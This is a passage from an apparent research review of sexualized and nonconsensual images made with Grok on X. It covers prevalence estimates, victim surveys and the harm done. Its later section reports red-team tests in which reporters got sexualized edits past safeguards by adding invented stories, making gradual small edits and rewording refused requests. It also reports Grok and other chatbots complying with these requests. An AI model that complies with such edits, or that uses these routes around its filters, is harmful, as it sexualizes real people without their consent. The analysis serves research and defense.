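The center also estimated that Grok made 23,338 sexualized images of children. This estimate is based on 101 images in the sample, each representing about 231 of the full 4.6 million images (101 times 231 is about 23,300). Because the count is small, the range around the estimate is fairly wide. The standard error is roughly the square root of the count, or about 10 images. A 95 percent range extends about twice that on either side, from 81 to 121 images in the sample, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 in total.

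Researchers reviewed the candidate images by hand and kept those in which the person was clearly under eighteen. This removed false alarms, but it couldn't recover images the software had missed, and it left out teenagers who could pass for adults, so labeling errors probably make the estimate too low. The estimate also excludes drawings. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), the center estimated that there were about 9,900 more sexualized images of children in a cartoon style.

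In the AI Forensics sample of 20,000 images, Bouchaud found that 2 percent, or about 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. Bouchaud reviewed these by hand and identified 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is 0.15 percent of the sample, less than a third of the center's 0.5 percent, and the gap is too large to be chance. The center's definition covered poses and situations as well as clothing, and most of the AI Forensics sampling period fell before the peak. Neither study counted how many different children the images showed.

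### The Delft study and its false alarms

From February 19 to March 27, 2026, Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology used ten accounts to load @Grok's public replies page at random times. Each visit returned about twenty recent conversations. They gathered about 2 million conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image made by Grok. They could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of these.

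The researchers used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that can read both text and images, to check whether the user in each conversation had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and whether Grok had complied. The model flagged 2,643 conversations, or 5.3 percent, as meeting both criteria. One of the researchers reviewed all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the total. The model was wrong about 42 percent of the conversations it flagged, so without the review the estimate would have been 73 percent too high.

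The model wrongly flagged 1,117 of the about 48,500 conversations that the reviewers did not count as abuse, an error rate of 2.3 percent. Because real cases were rare, even that low rate produced nearly as many false alarms as real cases. The same error rate would hardly affect the Center for Countering Digital Hate's overall estimate, since most images in its sample fit its definition. But it would badly distort a count of something rare, such as images of children, if nobody checked the results by hand.

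The Delft review looked only at conversations that the model had flagged, so it could not find cases the model had missed. To test the model, three of the researchers independently labeled 200 conversations, half flagged and half not. The model's recall on each question was about 98 percent, which the researchers took as a sign that it missed little. But in a test of this size, that figure corresponds to one miss on each question among the 100 unflagged conversations, which is too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. If 1 percent of all the unflagged conversations were real cases, there would be about 470 more of them, and the share would rise from 3 to 4 percent.

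The three labelers also sometimes disagreed about whether the person was real, whether the original and edited pictures showed the same person, and whether the result was intimate. Their agreement was about 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single reviewer made the final decisions, to limit how many people had to look at disturbing material.

### Why 65, 41 and 3 percent can all be right

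By the time the Delft researchers began, X had limited @Grok's image tools to paying subscribers and xAI had blocked many sexualized edits. AI Forensics had already measured the first effects, and its follow-up brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), reported that the share of images showing minimal attire had fallen below 10 percent by January 13 and 14.

| Study | Period | Sample | What it counted | Share |
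|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | Dec. 25 – Jan. 1 | 20,000 images | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Dec. 29 – Jan. 8 | 20,000 images | Any photorealistic person in revealing clothing or a sexual pose or situation | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | Jan. 1 – 7 | 525,000 images | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | Jan. 13 – 14 | Not given | Anyone in minimal attire | Below 10% |
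| Fontana and colleagues | Feb. 19 – Mar. 27 | 50,041 conversations | Explicit request for an intimate image of a real person, which Grok fulfilled | 3% |

The 65 and 41 percent figures cover nearly the same days, so most of the difference comes from the definitions. The newspaper counted only women. In the AI Forensics sample, women made up 81 percent of the people in minimal attire. If the same share applied to the people in the center's sexualized images, counting only women would lower the center's figure from 65 percent to about 53. The newspaper's deliberately cautious labeling could explain the rest.

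The 3 percent figure covers a different period from the 65 percent figure and uses a different definition. Pictures of invented women in swimsuits, and swimsuit pictures that nobody explicitly asked to have sexualized, count toward the 65 percent but not the 3 percent. Nobody has applied the Delft definition to images from early January, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 65 to 3 percent came from the new restrictions. Fontana and colleagues say their data can't show whether the abuse rose or fell.

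The two AI Forensics figures are the best evidence of a real decline because they use the same category before and after the restrictions. They show a drop from 53 percent to below 10 percent, which is larger than the halving of violations that X Corp. later reported to the Canadian regulator. But this drop may overstate the improvement, because a count of "minimal attire" might leave out some of the images Grok still made. Conger and colleagues found that after the restrictions, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

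AI Forensics found that verified accounts made 22 percent of the images before the subscription limit and virtually all of them afterward. Image-making also became a much smaller share of @Grok's activity. At least a quarter of the posts that mentioned @Grok in the last week of December asked for an image, while 2.5 percent of the Delft conversations contained one. The difference is about tenfold, though the first figure counts requests and the second counts finished images.

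The abuse continued after the restrictions. The Delft researchers found confirmed cases throughout their 37-day sample, averaging 41 a day. These cases made up a low single-digit percentage of the sampled images on most days and more than 6 percent on one day. The researchers can't estimate a total for X because they don't know what fraction of @Grok's images they collected.

### Who the images showed

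About 86 percent of the confirmed Delft conversations targeted one person, and most of the rest targeted two. Of the people targeted, 81 percent appeared feminine and 19 percent masculine. The researchers checked a sample of these labels by hand and found that the model had identified apparent gender correctly 99.5 percent of the time.

The model also sorted the targets by public role. It labeled 25 percent as content creators, 24 percent as celebrities and 23 percent as private individuals. The rest were adult content creators, politicians and others. These figures are much less reliable, because the model chose the right role only 52 percent of the time in the manual check, often confusing private individuals with content creators. The human labelers also struggled to tell these two groups apart, since a photograph and a short profile seldom show whether someone has a public career. Fontana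 and colleagues consider their figure for private individuals conservative because some people in the other groups may also be private. The opposite error is also possible, so it is safer to conclude only that private individuals were a substantial part of the total.

Famous people did not dominate the sample. The two most frequent names, both American entertainers, each appeared in 28 conversations, less than 2 percent of the cases. Elon Musk was also among the most frequent targets. The December images suggest the same pattern. Gemini recognized a public figure in only 6 percent of them, and Bouchaud inferred that most of the others probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers. However, that sample included harmless pictures, and Gemini may not have recognized people who are well known in only one country.

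### Small changes and repeat users

The Delft team used a language model to group summaries of the confirmed conversations into eleven kinds of request. About 60 percent of the conversations involved making clothing more revealing, 54 percent changing to a sexualized outfit, and 42 percent removing clothes or showing more of the body. Other kinds concerned pose, body shape or the surrounding scene. Three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds, and the average conversation included about three.

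Fontana and colleagues describe this as incremental editing, in which changes that each look minor add up to a sexual picture. Some users supplied a second photograph as a model for the outfit, so the text alone did not reveal what they wanted. Others saw a result and asked for further changes. The study does not show how often users edited in steps, because it measured which kinds of change occurred together, not the order in which users requested them, and one request can contain several changes.

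Several people can also edit the same picture. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted photographs of themselves and asked @Grok for something harmless, such as showing them as a ballerina. Other users then replied asking for sexualized or degrading versions, and @Grok complied, though the teenagers had not agreed to these edits.

A small group of users accounted for much of the abuse in the Delft sample. Of 19,998 people who requested images, 839 had at least one confirmed case. Most had only one, but 170 repeat users were responsible for 857 cases, or 56 percent of the total. The nine most active users made 309, an average of about 34 each.

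If X had suspended every user immediately after a first confirmed case, it would have prevented at most 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45 percent, and fewer if people opened new accounts. The other 839 were first cases, which only a safeguard acting before publication could have stopped. The sample probably understates repeat use, though, because it includes only some of @Grok's conversations, and a person who appears in it once may have made other requests.

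### What public samples leave out

All these studies cover pictures that @Grok posted on X, not those that people made privately in the Grok app or on its website. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok outside X and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Outsiders can see only conversations that users have shared, so these may not be representative of the rest.

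*The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, June 2026) covers a report that "not safe for work" uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. This suggests that sexual content was a large part of the product, but the figure doesn't measure abuse, because it includes sexual material about invented people and consenting adults.

Deleted posts are another gap, because samples collected late miss them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that by January 15, 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on X. The Delft team lost 1,436 conversations because the pictures had disappeared before the analysis. If none of those were abusive, the true share would be just under 3 percent, and if all of them were, it would be 5.8 percent. The real figure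 may well be above the bottom of that range, since users and moderators have more reason to delete abusive pictures than harmless ones.

X could fill many of these gaps from its own records, but it has resisted outside research. In late 2025, the Delft team requested data on Grok under a provision of the EU's Digital Services Act that gives researchers access to public material. X refused, and the team then collected the conversations by a method that the team acknowledges probably broke X's rules. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch into nonconsensual sexual images on the platform. In 2023, Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over an earlier study that used data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

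No sample can directly measure consent. The best indirect evidence from the surge is where people made their requests. Bouchaud found that 95 percent of mentions of @Grok were replies, and that 97.5 percent of those replies came from someone other than the original poster, so about 93 percent of mentions appeared under someone else's post. But these figures include people who only wanted a fact checked, and the original poster is not always the person in the photograph.

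Leaving out the 57 first-person requests in the Delft sample lowers the share for the later period only from 3.05 to 2.94 percent. No similar adjustment exists for the 3 million images, so the number that were nonconsensual is unknown. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reviewed the main public estimates and took no position on the exact volume. It concluded only that such images were present on the platforms of X Corp. and xAI, which the companies had not denied.

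## Who was harmed and how: surveys and interviews

The studies of Grok's output count images, and one woman may appear in dozens of them. Researchers have to survey or interview people to learn how many are victims, who makes the images, and what happens afterwards.

### Adults

The broadest survey of adults predates the Grok episode. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) covers 16,693 adults in ten countries, whom the polling firm YouGov surveyed in May and June 2023. Of these respondents, 2.2 percent said someone had made, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography of them since they turned 18. A little over 1 percent reported each of these acts, and some people reported more than one. Australia had the highest rate, at 3.7 percent, followed by South Korea at 3.1 and Mexico at 2.9. The researchers were from Google and universities in Australia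 and the United States.

The researchers asked people who reported an experience with digitally altered sexual images whether the material was a video and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. The 2.2 percent therefore leaves out anyone whose pictures were all stills, such as the edited photographs that @Grok posted. The survey also took place almost two years before @Grok could edit photographs, so it provides a baseline but doesn't measure how many adults are victims now.

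Most image-based sexual abuse in 2023 did not involve deepfakes. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025), a second paper from the same survey, found that 22.6 percent of respondents had experienced some form of this abuse, about ten times the share for deepfake videos. Younger people and LGBTQ+ people reported higher rates. Most victims said the perpetrator was a current or former partner.

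### Children and teenagers

Newer surveys cover minors. Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 657 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in November 2025 for *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). Thorn defined deepfake nudes as realistic-looking nude photos or videos of a real person, produced with technology, and asked the teenagers whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone had "ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of you". Four percent said yes. Seven percent had seen a deepfake nude of another young person, and another 13 percent weren't sure.

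A year earlier, Thorn had asked the same question of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Six percent said yes, as did 6 percent of the 724 who were under 18. The fall from 6 to 4 percent is weak evidence of a decline, because sampling error alone could produce a difference of more than two percentage points between groups of this size. Thorn also recruits minors from opt-in panels and through their parents, and it acknowledges that children from restrictive homes, or with the worst experiences, may be less likely to take part. The newer survey closed on December 1, 2025, three weeks before the edit button appeared on X.

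UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, used a stronger sampling method. With the polling firm Ipsos, it ran nationally representative household surveys of children aged 12 to 17 and their parents or caregivers in 11 countries. In February 2026, it reported that at least 1.2 million children had said someone turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, this was 1 child in 25. Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) wrongly presents 1 in 25 as the rate across all 11. In the worst-affected countries, 4 percent of children reported this abuse within a single year, the same share that Thorn found among American teenagers over their whole lives.

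### Victims who never find out

All of these rates depend on victims knowing about the images. When Thorn's surveys asked teenagers whether anyone had made deepfake nudes of them, they could answer yes or no or decline to say, but they could not say they were unsure. Education Week (2025) noted that 27 percent of the young people who told Thorn they had made such images had not shared them. That is six or seven of only 24 people, so the true share could be very different. When a maker keeps a picture private, the person in it will probably answer no. A Danish woman in the ten-country survey wrote that it was hard not to wonder whether you had "become a victim yourself without knowing it". Victims on X may be more likely to find out, because @Grok's reply often appears beneath their own post.

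Secrecy may help explain why men and boys report being targeted at higher rates than women and girls, even though women and girls predominate in studies of the images. In the ten-country survey, 1.6 percent of men and 0.7 percent of women said someone had created deepfake pornography of them. In Thorn's latest survey, the rates were 5 percent for boys and 2 percent for girls. In the Delft study, by contrast, four in five people targeted through @Grok appeared feminine.

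Men may be more likely to learn of the images because abusers threaten them more often. Someone who threatens to publish a picture has to tell the victim that it exists, and Umbach and colleagues note that men reported more of these threats than women in several earlier studies. Careless answers could also contribute. When the true rate is around 1 percent, false answers from fewer than one man in a hundred would be enough to produce the whole difference between men and women in the ten-country survey. The surveys are good evidence that men and boys are among the victims, but weak evidence about whether men or women are targeted more.

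### Who makes the images, and why

In the ten-country survey, 1.8 percent of adults admitted making, sharing or threatening to share deepfake pornography. Men were more than twice as likely as women to say they had made it (1.5 percent versus 0.6 percent). The combined rate for the three acts was highest in the United States, at 2.6 percent, and lowest in Belgium, at 0.3 percent. People have a reason to hide this behavior from pollsters, so the real rates are probably higher.

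Estimates of how many American teenagers have made sexual content with AI depend heavily on what the survey asked. Thorn found that 2 percent had made deepfake nudes of someone else. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) draws on a nationally representative survey of 1,314 teenagers from the fall of 2025. In *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*, Fowler, who works for the organization, reports that 8 percent had made "AI sexual content", including 11 percent of boys and 4 percent of girls. That phrase can include pictures of invented people, so the 8 percent is not a rate of abuse. However, nearly one in five teenagers had made such content or knew someone who had, and almost two-thirds of that group said it involved a friend, an ex, a classmate or someone else in their social circle.

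Thorn asked the 24 young people who admitted making deepfake nudes why they did it. A 14-year-old boy wanted revenge on someone who had bullied him, and an 18-year-old woman did it on a dare. Others mentioned curiosity or sexual arousal. About three-quarters had made images of women or girls, and more had depicted adults than minors. The group is too small to show which motives are most common, but their variety supports McGlynn and Rackley's objection to the label "revenge porn".

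These motives also suggest that small obstacles could deter some people. Someone who plans to blackmail a former partner will probably look for another tool if the first one blocks the request, but a teenager acting on a dare may give up. One 17-year-old told Common Sense Media's researchers that part of the appeal was having "no hurdles or anything you have to jump over". Most of the makers in Thorn's survey learned about the tools on social media, and about half found them through search engines.

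### Cases in schools

Journalists have documented many cases in which pupils used AI tools to make sexual images of their classmates. Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* maps 88 incidents in 28 countries, in a project with the magazine WIRED. The incidents affected more than 640 children, mostly girls. Many of the news articles behind the map don't give the number of pupils involved, and the map leaves out cases that never reached the press. UNICEF's figure of 1.2 million is far higher, which suggests that very little of this abuse is reported in the news.

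Teachers and other school staff are targets as well as students. 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes, Report Shows* describes a survey of American teachers. Among those who had heard of nonconsensual deepfakes circulating at their school, 58 percent said the images showed a student, and 43 percent said they showed a teacher or other member of staff.

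Victims usually have to keep seeing the people who made or shared the images. In an American case that 404 Media described, the boy who had used the app stayed home the next day, while the girls came to school and found his friends defending him. One girl told her mother that the boys now denied seeing anything, though they had. Fowler recounts a Wall Street Journal report about another school, where boys used an "undressing" website on roughly 50 classmates. One of the girls was so disturbed by the boys' glances in the hallways that she eventually switched to online school.

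Young victims also seek help less often than other young people think they would in the same situation. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 62 percent of those who had not been victims thought they would tell a parent or another trusted relative, but only 34 percent of the 82 victims had done so. Likewise, 53 percent of non-victims thought they would go to the police, but only 21 percent of victims had. Umbach, Henry and Beard found that 31 percent of adult victims of image-based sexual abuse of any kind had neither reported it nor told anyone.

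### What the harm consists of

In 2021, McGlynn and other researchers published an analysis of interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse. Fontana and colleagues summarize the harm as extending beyond immediate distress to social rupture, isolation and existential threat.

Social rupture is a break in a person's life and relationships. A victim may not know which colleagues or relatives have seen the pictures, so ordinary meetings with them become difficult. She may stop trusting people, withdraw from them and become isolated. The threat continues because anyone who has a copy can post it again, even years later and after a website has removed it. Other interview studies that Umbach, Henry and Beard reviewed found similar effects, including constant vigilance, self-blame, fear of further abuse, depression and suicidal thoughts.

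Interviews can show what forms the harm takes, but not how common each form is. People who agree to a long interview may also have been more seriously affected than others. Surveys find more variation. In an earlier study by Henry and colleagues, 61 percent of 957 victims reported negative feelings, such as shame or fear for their safety, about their most significant experience, while the rest reported neutral or positive feelings. Women in the ten-country survey reported greater harm than men, although both had experienced image-based sexual abuse at the same rate.

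### Whether it matters that the images are fake

McGlynn and her colleagues did their interviews before today's image generators existed. Their findings may not apply to a picture that everyone knows is fake, because it doesn't reveal the victim's actual body or lead viewers to believe she posed for it.

The philosopher Carl Öhman called a version of this problem the "pervert's dilemma". As Umbach and colleagues describe it, making a deepfake in private seems comparable to having a sexual fantasy, which people generally don't condemn. Öhman answers that the practice looks acceptable only in isolation, and that its wrongness becomes clear in the context of gender inequality and violence against women. His argument may explain why the practice is wrong, but it doesn't show how much a particular victim suffers.

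Some young people think sexual images do less harm, or none, when they are fake. In the Common Sense Media survey, nearly a quarter of teenagers who had encountered AI sexual content said fake nudes were less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt". In Thorn's 2024 survey, 9 percent of respondents said deepfake nudes did not harm the person shown, and the most common reason they gave was that the images weren't real. A 16-year-old girl told Thorn that panic and fear disappear once everyone knows the image is fake: "It's not actually you, so there's no pressure."

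Part of the harm depends on people believing the picture is real. Of the 84 percent of Thorn's respondents who thought deepfake nudes were harmful, a quarter said one reason was that viewers take them for real. A 15-year-old girl said that victims "have no way to prove" that an image is fake. A reliable label could reduce this part of the harm.

But a label would not stop people from using the picture to humiliate her. The boys who targeted the 50 classmates knew the pictures were false because they had made them, yet one girl still left the building because of how the boys glanced at her. On X, readers could often see the user's instruction directly above @Grok's picture, so they knew it was an edit, but the woman was still sexualized in front of them. Ding and colleagues report that the crude face swaps of the 2010s were extremely harmful to the people shown, although they were much less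 realistic than current images.

Fake pictures also let people threaten to expose someone who has never taken an intimate photograph. When Thorn asked about sexual extortion, 6 percent of teenagers said someone had tried to make them do something by threatening to show a sexual image of them. The question covered both real and fake images without separating them, so the share that involved AI is unknown.

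The public judges nonconsensual sexual imagery somewhat less harshly when it is fake. Umbach and colleagues asked respondents to rate acts from −2 to 2, with higher scores for acts they thought the law should punish. Posting real intimate images without consent scored 0.27 points higher than sharing deepfake pornography of an ordinary person, and secretly filming someone scored 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake. In a 2021 study that they cite, respondents considered making and posting deepfake pornography highly harmful even when it was labeled as fake.

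These ratings come mostly from people who have not been victims. A better test would compare the mental health of people depicted in synthetic images with that of people whose real photographs were shared, which the surveys described here don't do. The victims' accounts show that a fake can hurt people, but they can't establish that it hurts as much as a real photograph.

### Attitudes to making, sharing and viewing

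For *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 people in the United States to imagine that someone had made deepfakes of them without their consent. Respondents strongly opposed making the images and opposed sharing them even more, especially if they showed a sexual act. Some were more accepting of people who sought out such images.

The ten-country survey found the same order. Respondents judged sharing deepfake pornography of ordinary people 0.68 points more severely than viewing it, which they judged least severely of all the acts. Men judged viewing nearly 0.6 points less severely than women did. Respondents judged acts against celebrities only 0.03 points less severely than acts against ordinary people, but 6.2 percent had watched deepfake pornography of a celebrity, about twice as many as had watched it of an ordinary person.

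In the 2025 Common Sense Media survey, 82 percent of teenagers who had encountered AI sexual content said making a sexual deepfake of someone without permission should be illegal. The earlier surveys asked adults different questions, so it is hard to tell whether attitudes have hardened since then.

### Abuse without nudity

The surveys of victims ask about nudes or pornography. A woman whom @Grok showed in a bikini could truthfully answer no to both Thorn's question and the one in the ten-country survey, so the published rates leave out much of what happened on X. Fontana and colleagues found that a fifth of the abusive conversations in their sample included a request to change the person's pose or the camera angle, and a tenth included a request to enlarge part of the body. Such edits can sexualize a person without removing any clothing.

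Other edits can be abusive even if a classifier doesn't label them as sexual. A user might threaten a woman by adding injuries to a photograph in which she is fully clothed. A user might also edit out her hijab, which could expose her to the consequences that Blum-Dumontet describes.

### Withdrawal from public life

The abuse can also push women out of public discussion. Ding and colleagues describe victims who retreat from online spaces because they fear harassment. They also cite 2024 research by the nonprofit American Sunlight Project that found sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress on eleven websites. Twenty-five of the 26 were women, although women held fewer than a third of the seats.

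People who have not been victims also worry. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a nationally representative survey of 1,403 British adults in which women were significantly more likely than men to fear becoming a target of deepfake pornography. In some of the countries UNICEF studied, up to two-thirds of children said they worried that someone could use AI to make fake sexual images of them.

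Two-thirds of teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey were concerned that someone might depict them in AI sexual content without their consent, and girls worried more than boys. Many of the worried teenagers had made their accounts private or posted fewer photographs of themselves, and nearly one in ten had deleted an account. This is the most direct survey evidence of withdrawal, but it covers only teenagers' social media habits, not how many women have turned down public roles or left politics because of the images.

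## Experiments on safeguards: why filters and changes to models let abuse through

Victims rarely know how a picture got past the filters. Researchers and journalists investigate this by sending requests to image tools and recording the results. They choose both the photograph and the wording, so they can change one thing at a time, which is impossible with pictures collected from X.

### Retests of Grok after the January restrictions

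xAI says that by January 14, 2026, it had blocked sexualized edits of real people in every version of Grok. Nine Reuters reporters began testing the chatbot the same day with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating pictures, often adding an invented story in which the person had not agreed. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results. From January 14 to 16, Grok produced sexualized pictures for 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

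On January 27 and 28, Grok produced sexualized pictures for 29 of 43 requests, or 67 percent, down from 82 percent earlier. Chance alone could explain a drop of that size in such small samples, and Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. The remaining requests may not all have failed because of a safeguard. Only seven of Grok's replies described a request as inappropriate. In other cases, Grok returned an error, nothing at all or a picture of somebody else.

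CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* describes a similar test on January 26, using a photograph of a reporter who had agreed to it. The edit worked in the free Grok app and for verified users on X, in Britain and over connections that appeared to come from Belgium and the United States. Grok's reply stated that it didn't know who was in the picture and treated the request as "fictional/fun image editing". A chatbot's account of its own rules may be wrong, but Grok made the edit without confirmation of consent.

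A reporter at The Verge got Grok to remove clothing from photographs of himself, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. Grok did this in its app, in the chatbot on X and on its website, which did not require an account. xAI had rated the risk as low in its privacy assessment, partly because it expected abusers to need an account.

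Reuters found that the public @Grok account no longer posted as many of these pictures, which fits the sharp drop AI Forensics measured. xAI's restrictions apparently worked better on public replies than on the tools people used in private.

### When the instruction and the photograph both look harmless

A filter has to consider the photograph and the instruction together to recognize many abusive edits, but some large image editors seem to judge mainly the instruction. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested image editors on 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe, covering eleven kinds of risk such as sexual content, violence and hate. They paired every picture with the same nine instructions, so any difference in how a tool treated safe and unsafe pictures had to come from the pictures. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, three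 were protective, such as blurring sensitive details, and three asked the tool to add or emphasize harmful content.

The researchers sent all 5,940 combinations to image editors from Google (Gemini), OpenAI (GPT) and Alibaba (Qwen). They tested two versions of Qwen, Alibaba's online service and the open-weight model it is based on, which they ran on their own computers. The table shows the share of edits that each system blocked, counting persistent errors in the online version of Qwen as blocks.

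| System | Harmful instruction, any picture | Neutral instruction, unsafe picture | Neutral or protective instruction, safe picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1% | 24.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT | 81.6% | 22.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, online service | 7.2% | 12.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen, downloaded copy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the instruction was harmful, the picture made almost no difference to whether the edit was allowed. Gemini allowed 13.1 percent of these edits on safe pictures and 12.7 percent on unsafe ones. When the instruction was neutral, Gemini and GPT blocked more edits of unsafe pictures than of safe ones, but only by about 14 to 16 percentage points. GPT refused every edit with one harmful instruction but allowed a third of the edits with another, although a moderation tool had scored the two instructions as equally risky. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT was reacting to particular words.

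These unsafe pictures already contained the harmful material, whereas synthetic NCII often starts from an ordinary photograph, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the abuse itself. But a tool that relies mainly on the words would have little basis for refusing a mild request about an ordinary photograph. OpenAI's newer monitor, which examines the text and the photograph together, is meant to address this weakness. The study tested an older and smaller OpenAI model.

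Researchers' scoring methods can have a similar gap. *UniSAFE* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that handle both text and images, uses an AI judge to evaluate edited pictures. The judge receives the original, the result and the instruction, but must base its verdict "exclusively on what the Generated Image actually depicts". This rule makes the scoring consistent, but it also means the verdict can't take consent into account.

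### One request at a time

A tool that judges each request separately may approve a series of small edits whose combined effect it would have refused. The Delft researchers saw signs of this on X, where many abusive conversations combined several minor changes. In the Reuters test, a reporter submitted a photograph of a male colleague and warned that the man was shy about his body. After getting a picture, the reporter added that the colleague had been abused as a child, and later that the man had seen the pictures and was crying. Grok kept generating sexualized images although the conversation by then contained ample evidence of harm, even if each new request differed only slightly from the last.

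In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested long conversations more systematically. In May and June 2026, they tried to get harmful content from four popular chatbots, and about one in three attempts succeeded. Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version of the same request, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it could start, and ChatGPT fell in between. The one-in-three figure covers many kinds of harm, so the rate for image edits could be quite different.

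A service could catch gradual changes by comparing each new picture with the photograph the user first uploaded, not just with the previous version. It would have to keep the original and the earlier instructions for the whole session. Even then, someone could save a partly edited picture and upload it as a new original.

### Filters that look for nudity

Yang and colleagues found that the online tools blocked far more edits when the picture was sexual. Across all nine instructions, Gemini allowed 65 percent of edits to safe pictures in the sexual category but only 24 percent of edits to unsafe ones. For GPT, the figures were 60 and 15 percent. Even the online version of Qwen, which blocked little else, blocked 62 percent of edits to unsafe sexual pictures. In most other categories, the difference between safe and unsafe pictures was small or reversed. The researchers attribute the contrast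 to classifiers for explicit material, which companies have used for more than a decade.

These classifiers are good at finding what their developers built them to find. *SafeEditor* (2025), a study of repairing unsafe pictures after generation, used a simple classifier to detect overtly harmful images but describes it as too limited for complex cases, which went to a larger model. A clothed woman in a sexualized pose may be one of those cases, since the picture contains little or none of the bare skin that an explicit-image filter looks for. The Reuters reporters never asked for full nudity or sex acts, and most of their requests succeeded. They couldn't see Grok's filters, so the result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

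SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes a small experiment that The Guardian published in October 2026. A reporter gave several chatbots an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. ChatGPT and Grok did so immediately. Gemini first refused, citing consent, but produced a picture of her with uncovered hair after the reporter reworded the request. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit.

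Both ChatGPT and Grok refused to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT explained that a hijab only covers the head, whereas removing the dress would expose the woman's body. Grok offered a "less explicit version" instead, such as underwear or a different outfit. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) says the chatbots refused "some requests" to remove dresses, so they may not have refused every time. A few requests can't establish how often such edits succeed, but they show that a tool can reject nudity and still allow the kind of edit that Blum-Dumontet found could ruin a woman's life.

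### Removing a subject from the training pictures

Filters on requests and generated images have to recognize abuse each time someone attempts it. Developers would prefer a model that cannot draw abusive pictures at all, but image models can combine things they learned separately. A model that has seen ordinary pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults may be able to produce CSAM without having seen any. Child-safety groups therefore recommend removing images of children from training data that includes adult sexual material, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

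In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding pictures of children so that they could be removed from training data. The best method found 94 percent of them in a test set, but it also flagged 35 percent of the pictures without children. In a collection of billions, the 6 percent of children's pictures it missed would still amount to millions.

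The researchers then trained models from scratch on two collections, with and without the filter. One collection had about 34 million pictures, of which an estimated 519,000 still showed children after filtering. Since generating CSAM would be illegal and unethical, they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute. Glasses, like nudity, can affect how recognizable someone is and whether they look like a child. Human raters judged whether each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses.

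Creţu and colleagues measured difficulty as the number of attempts a user would need for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, this is the smallest n for which 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ reaches 0.95. With the filtered models, a user would need between 7 and 12 attempts, so roughly 22 to 39 percent of individual attempts succeeded. Raters judged the children in the filtered models' images to be six to eight years older than those from unfiltered models, but their average age was still about 14 or 15.

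Filtering therefore made the forbidden picture somewhat harder to produce. A company that hosts the model might notice repeated attempts, but nobody is watching when it runs on a private computer. Further training on ordinary pictures of children brought the number of attempts needed back to about the same as for an unfiltered model. Filtering also made no measurable difference when the researchers adapted a model to depict a particular child.

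These were small models based on an old design, and glasses are only a rough substitute for sexual content. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be less effective on larger training sets, because more pictures of children would slip through. For adults, the equivalent is filtering out nudity. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed pictures that a classifier scored as highly explicit, yet other researchers still got sexual pictures from the models.

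### Newer generators understand more

Some earlier models looked safer than they were because they often failed to draw what the user asked for. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five newer models that combine language understanding and image generation in one system. They gave each model 1,184 prompts designed to elicit sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise unsafe pictures, and generated ten per prompt, or 82,880 in total. They switched off all external filters to measure what the models themselves produced, then labeled the results with OpenAI's moderation tool.

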